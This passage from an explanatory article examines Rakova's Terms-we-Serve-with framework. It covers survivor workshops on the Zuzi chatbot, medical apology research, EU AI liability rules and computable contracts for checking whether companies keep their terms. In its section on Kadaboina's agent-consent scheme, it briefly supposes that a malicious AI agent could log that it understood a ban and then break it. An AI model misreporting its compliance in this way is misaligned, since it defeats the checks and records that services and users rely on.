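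Survivors did take part in a later assessment of the chatbot, by then called Zuzi, between November 2023 and February 2024. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes two two-hour workshops, which Rakova helped organise, with 27 participants, including six survivors, eight social workers and service providers, and two police officers. Participants wrote scenarios about a fictional survivor and then tried the chatbot with scenarios of their own. Some found it comforting, "like an older sister with legal knowledge". But it often missed the user's main problem or kept returning to the same points, and it told people not to share personal details while asking where they were. One person compared its probing questions to a police interrogation.

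Participants also asked how users could report unsafe answers as they happened, and how anyone would act on those reports. This suggests that the clear complaints route the first workshop recommended did not yet exist. Participants warned that abusers may monitor a victim's phone, which complicates the earlier advice to follow up with everyone who complains. A reply could put a survivor in danger, so the service would first have to ask whether and how it can safely send one.

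Kwanele promised modest changes to the chatbot's wording and content and considered adding a way to give feedback, but it made no formal changes during the assessment. Data & Society found that the developers were mainly interested in improving the model's performance and may not have been ready for deeper questions about the risks of using a chatbot for this purpose. The workshops were in English and did not include minors or rural survivors outside Kwanele's network.

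### What became of the chatbot

Kwanele, which became Gender Rights in Tech (GRIT), continued the project and showed the chatbot to staff and students at the University of Cape Town in July 2024, as Julius (2024) reported in *GRIT introduces AI chatbot to UCT staff and students*. GRIT's MIT Solve competition entry, *Zuzi* (2025), describes a service for WhatsApp, Facebook and the web in English, Zulu and Setswana. In November 2025, the BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy* reported that GRIT was about to add Zuzi to its mobile app. The team said the app had 13,000 users and had received about 10,000 requests for help in September. Those figures predate Zuzi's launch in the app and don't measure how well the chatbot works.

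Trialogue Knowledge Hub's *Gender responsive monitoring and evaluation in feminist tech spaces* explains that GRIT tries to judge that by looking at the emotional tone of conversations, the questions people repeat and the points where they stop replying. These could reveal failures that nobody formally reports, but the article gives no results. By August 2026, GRIT was extending Zuzi to provide information about abortion. In *Bots and Barriers*, GRIT's head of safeguarding, Koekemoer (2026), calls such tools a helpful stopgap but no replacement for human care. GRIT evidently found the chatbot worth continuing, but that is not evidence that Terms-we-Serve-with made it safer or gave its users a better way to complain.

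### What medicine shows about apology

Rakova and her co-authors base their case for apology on medical error. Patients and doctors both say they want explanation and apology after a mistake, and mediation can provide a setting for both. The article proposes a similar process for AI, in which the company discloses an error and apologises as part of resolving the dispute.

The best-known evidence comes from the University of Michigan's health system, which began to investigate errors, disclose them and offer compensation when it was at fault. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Kachalia and colleagues found that the monthly rate of new claims per 100,000 patient encounters fell from 7.03 to 4.52, and the rate of lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. But this was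 a before-and-after comparison at one institution, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during part of the period. A 2018 study, also led by Kachalia, compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had such programmes with similar hospitals that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other results did not change significantly, and none of the four did worse.

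Apology without the rest of the programme has a weaker record. Most American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, in the hope that doctors will apologise more and patients will sue less. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested this in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, using eight years of claims from a large malpractice insurer. The laws increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for surgeons. One possible reason for the increases is that patients learn from an apology about an error they would not otherwise have discovered. A patient who then sues may be getting justice, so the finding mainly weakens the case for apology as a way to save money.

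The hospital programmes are therefore a better model for AI companies than the apology laws, but they include compensation, which does not appear in Rakova's draft clauses. Hospitals also disclose errors knowing that patients can sue them for malpractice. A company that has capped its liability at $100 has much less reason to make a fair offer. These studies also mostly measure the hospitals' claims and costs rather than whether patients felt that anyone had repaired the harm.

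Rakova and her co-authors write that "justice requires more than an apology" and that it also takes material resources, legal frameworks and institutions that can guarantee the harm will not happen again. According to the Mozilla Foundation, they do not intend disclosure as a way to avoid accountability. To put that into a contract, the drafters would have to add a duty to compensate people and a deadline for fixing the system.

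### Legal rights in the European Union

Some rights to contest an automated decision do not depend on a company's terms. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people affected by certain fully automated decisions can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people affected by some decisions that a person made using a high-risk AI system to a clear explanation of the system's role. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* treats this as an extension of the right to contest, but Article 86 provides only for an explanation. An explanation would still have met the main demand of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed.

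The AI Act also requires public bodies and some private providers of public services to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. The assessment must describe the arrangements for complaints. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, which gives them a reviewer the company did not choose. The rules for high-risk systems take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them.

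None of these provisions guarantees compensation. Rakova had cited the Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

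A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data without proving that the company was careless, and the company cannot exclude this liability in its terms. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a person wrongly refused a loan by a scoring model would have to rely on other laws or on any remedy the user agreement provides.

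## Writing terms that software can check

A right to complain is of little use to people who never find out that a company broke its promise. A chatbot company may agree to delete conversations on request, for example, but its users cannot look inside its servers to see whether it did. Rakova and Ma proposed using computable contracts, which express some terms in a form that a computer can check or carry out and leave the rest in ordinary language.

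The drafters first choose a term with a measurable outcome, such as a promise to delete a conversation within 30 days of a request. A programmer then writes code to check that the deletion date is no more than 30 days after the request date. The company's system supplies both dates. If the company has missed the deadline, the program triggers a result the parties agreed on in advance, such as notifying the user and an outside reviewer.

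A smart contract goes further than checking terms. It is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out a transaction itself once certain conditions are met. For example, it might pay compensation when a flight is late. Carbon markets already use smart contracts for transactions, but Rakova and colleagues wanted computable contracts for "compliance checking". A false alarm from a compliance check wastes someone's time, but a mistaken payment by a smart contract may be hard to reverse.

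### From user-side checks to contracts

Rakova had proposed something similar while she was at Accenture. *Dynamic Algorithmic Service Agreements Perspective* (Rakova and Kahn, 2019) described small programs that could run on a user's device and check each output of an AI system as it arrived. Users would choose the checks and adjust their settings. One check would estimate how much effort it takes to make a recommender system respond to a change in a person's tastes, and warn the user if the estimate passed a threshold. A school board could write another to check whether recommended material suited its pupils' ages.

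Outside groups could write many of these programs without access to the model. But a program on one person's device has only that person's results, so it cannot detect whether the system treats someone else better. Rakova and Kahn left prototypes to future work.

In 2022, Rakova and Ma led a session on licences and contracts for AI at MozFest, Mozilla's festival. According to MozFest's *The role of licenses in Trustworthy AI* (2022), they wanted to discuss how people could give adequate consent and still contest an algorithm's results, and which kinds of computational contract might help. In a paper with Shelby the same year, they gave their framework five dimensions: co-constitution, productive friction, veto power, verification and accountability. For verification, individuals and communities would use open-source tools to check whether a company was keeping to the terms. The tools would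 also pass reports of harm to civil society groups with the expertise to act on them.

### One rule for carbon credits

The 2022 paper illustrates the framework with MetaForest, a fictional company that uses drones and machine learning to restore ecosystems. One of its models uses satellite and drone images of a property to estimate how much the landowner has reduced emissions by looking after the land. Landowners can sell carbon credits for that amount through brokers once the credits pass a regulatory check. Rakova and colleagues warn that such a model might reproduce historical inequities and treat farmers in the Global South unfairly. The agreement would therefore include a computable contract that runs on each of the model's recommendations, and farmers could report estimates they considered unfair.

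The paper does not write out the contract. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers.

```
for each credit estimate:
    if there is no field measurement from the past 12 months:
        hold the sale and request a measurement
    else:
        gap = |estimate - measurement| / measurement
        if gap > 10%:
            hold the sale
            notify the landowner and an outside reviewer
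        else:
            let the sale go ahead
```

If the model estimates 80 tonnes and the field measurement is 100, the gap is 20% and the program holds the sale. An estimate of 92 tonnes would pass.

The rule checks accuracy on a single plot, which is one part of fair treatment. It would miss a small but consistent bias. If the model underestimated every small farm by 9% and overestimated every large estate by 9%, all the sales would go ahead. A further rule could compare the average errors for small and large properties, but the drafters would have to realise that they should compare by size.

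Rules of this kind can't answer some questions. A field measurement shows how much carbon the trees hold, but a credit is for avoided emissions, which depend on what would have happened without the landowner's efforts. The rule also can't determine whether the price is fair, or why some families have so little land to earn credits from. It could make things worse, because a farmer loses income while a sale is on hold, even when the mistake is the company's. The agreement could require MetaForest to pay for the measurement and advance the undisputed amount, but only people who know how farmers live are likely to think of that.

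### Turning a complaint into data

Farmers' reports could reveal some of what the rule misses, if someone can compare them. Rakova and her collaborators planned an ontology for this, a structured vocabulary of categories and how they relate. According to her 2022 essay for the Mozilla Foundation, the ontology would describe the AI system's inputs and outputs for the task, the harm as the person perceived it, and the system's internal state, including its models of the world, itself and others. Prompts in the product would then help users make such reports.

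The categories of harm come from *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani, Henne and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 172 earlier works and sorted the harms into five types. The MetaForest examples in this table are invented.

| Type of harm | Meaning | Possible example at MetaForest |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | Loss of money or opportunity | A low estimate reduces a farmer's income |
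| Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some groups | Estimates are less accurate for small mixed farms |
| Representational | Demeaning or stereotyped portrayal | The app labels traditional land use as neglect |
| Interpersonal | Harm to relationships, safety or privacy | A neighbour uses drone images to watch a family |
| Social system | Damage to society or the environment | Inflated credits allow other companies to pollute more |

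A farmer's report might then contain the date of the satellite image, the estimate of 80 tonnes and the label "allocative". A reviewer could search for similar reports from the same valley. The system's internal state is harder to record, because a neural network does not store its model of the world in a form people can easily read. The company could log the model's version and settings, which would help reviewers but would record far less than the essay describes.

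Fixed categories also lose detail. The same low estimate could be an allocative harm or a quality-of-service harm, depending on whether the farmer objects to the lost money or to the neighbours' better estimates. The form would still need space for people to describe the problem in their own words. In an October 2023 post, Rakova listed an ontology of user-perceived AI failures among the results of adopting the framework, but the post does not include one.

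### Renewing consent when the terms change

The MetaForest agreement can change only if local communities, policymakers and other stakeholders approve the change in workshops. That would rule out the kind of one-sided revision Character.AI made while it was looking for a buyer. The 2022 paper does not specify how many people have to agree, or what happens if two communities disagree. A simple safeguard would be to keep the old version in force until the stakeholders approve a new one. The example is more specific about veto power, because the agreement also sets out when MetaForest must retire a model, for instance if ecosystem changes have made it biased.

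In their 2023 article, Rakova and colleagues criticise "static consent" and want individual users to be able to consent or refuse on an ongoing basis. But people can accept later requests as automatically as they accepted the first. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) describes building, for a consumer technology company, a system that blocked users until they had accepted the latest terms. Users spent a median of under four seconds on the acceptance screen. This is one engineer's recollection of one unnamed company, but it suggests that asking more often will not make people read the terms.

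Kadaboina proposes that terms be read by AI agents, which increasingly call on other companies' agents to complete tasks for people. A service would publish its terms as separate clauses that software can read. Before using the service, an agent would have to record whether it understood each clause and whether it disputed any. The service would block only the functions governed by a disputed clause. Before each action, the agent would log the relevant clause, its decision and its reasons. It would have to consent again if the terms changed, if it began acting for a different person, or if its own model, tools or instructions changed, since a new model might interpret the same clause differently.

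In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a data-analysis agent's terms, including a ban on using session data for behavioural profiling. The check blocked the marketing agent's request to profile customers and allowed a request for statistical analysis.

Blocking only the disputed functions is a practical way to carry out the partial refusal that Rakova's opt-out clause left vague. But the scheme relies on agents to report honestly, so a malicious agent could record that it understood a ban and then break it. The scheme also mainly protects the service, which holds the authoritative records, whereas Rakova wanted users to be able to check on the company. Users may still know nothing about the terms their agents accept.

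### Reminders and automatic enforcement

Another 2026 project tries to involve people more. Huang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Living Contracts*, showed 18 people in the United States three interactive mock-ups for renting a home:

- LeaseCompare let them search for apartments by lease terms as well as by rent.
- LeaseRead added notes on local law, comics and what-if scenarios to a lease.
- LeaseTrack followed rights and obligations after signing, and included imaginary devices such as a speaker that offers to lower its volume during the lease's quiet hours.

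All 18 participants said the legal notes taught them about rights they had not known they had. When they chose an apartment for a fictional student, 16 picked the most expensive one, at $1,500, which had the most tenant-friendly lease. They were not spending their own money, so this is weak evidence of what they would pay. Ten said that in past searches they had often not received a contract until they had put in so much effort that they were reluctant to walk away. Better software would not help them unless landlords released their leases earlier.

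The devices made people more uneasy. Thirteen worried that companies or governments could get hold of the data, and eight wanted devices that only gave reminders. Nine pointed out that people may not intend to enforce every clause uniformly. One participant, a landlord, said he might waive a late fee for a tenant who had just paid for a family funeral. In *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, Levy similarly argues that smart contracts neglect the social ways people use and enforce agreements.

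The researchers were exploring ideas and did not test whether the mock-ups improved anyone's understanding. Still, the participants' reactions support Rakova and Ma's preference for checking compliance rather than automating transactions, and suggest that people should decide what to do about a breach.

### What happened to the prototype

Kadaboina published code for the agent proposal. Rakova's fellowship profile at the Mozilla Foundation describes her as "building an open-source prototype that leverages computable contracts", but it does not link to code, and the prototype has no obvious public release. Her 2022 essay also mentions a prototype, then being built, for people's interactions with large language models.

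Computable contracts also became less prominent in the framework. In a later post for the Mozilla Foundation, Rakova and colleagues no longer included verification among the five dimensions, but they were still "evaluating" computable contracts for privacy policies, content moderation policies and similar agreements. The conference version of the 2023 article calls for open-source tools for reporting harm, but it does not mention computable contracts or give a reason for the change. The fictional MetaForest is therefore still the most detailed account of how verification would work.

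### Insurance as an easier case

*Comparative Perspectives on Deploying Computable Contracts* (Ma, Careme and Carlson, 2024) describes work on computable contracts that began at the insurer AXA in 2018. One AXA subsidiary can automatically check whether a policy covers a claim for motor or home assistance, in a business that handles about 1.5 million claims a year. AXA Switzerland uses similar checks on about 200,000 claims a year. Another tool has cut the time to design and validate a policy from several days to a few hours.

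At Stanford, Ma's research centre encoded parts of a student health insurance policy so that students could ask what it covered. It was testing the system with groups of students in 2024. The campus health service worried about being responsible if the software misinformed students, so the researchers kept it separate from the service's own systems. They also found that encoding hundreds of policies would take a lot of human work. In an early experiment, OpenAI's o1-preview model encoded a simplified hospital policy and used the code to answer 83% of coverage questions correctly. Newer models would probably do better, so the work may be less of an obstacle now.

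These projects show that computable contracts can work on a large scale, at least for insurance. Ma and colleagues report "dramatic improvements in accuracy and consistency", but they give no error rates for AXA's systems and do not compare the systems' decisions with those of human staff. Insurance is unusually suitable because a policy already lists conditions, exclusions and amounts, and the insurer saves money by automating them. AXA also runs the checks on its own contracts, whereas Rakova's proposal needs a company to let outsiders check whether it has broken its promises, which would not save the company money in the same way.

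### Vague terms and the company's data

Many important terms have no obvious test. A local law that allowed only "fair and reasonable" fines confused the landlord in the lease study. Drafters could replace those words with a fixed limit, but then nobody could adjust a fine to the circumstances. It would be better to let the program handle the clear cases and send the others to a person. For example, it could accept late fees below $50, flag those above $200 and refer anything in between to a reviewer. People would judge almost all cases involving terms about dignity or a sincere apology.

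Ensuring that the data are accurate is harder. A company that missed its deadline for deleting a conversation could enter a false date, and the program would report that the company had complied. MetaForest partly avoids this problem because local people can use open-source tools to collect their own environmental data. Rakova and Kahn's checks avoid it by using outputs that have already reached the user's device.

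Rakova and Kahn also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement about data without revealing the data. A company could use one to prove that it had run the agreed check on its private records, but not that the records were true. Users cannot independently check whether a company has deleted their conversations, so the agreement would have to give an outside auditor access to the company's servers.
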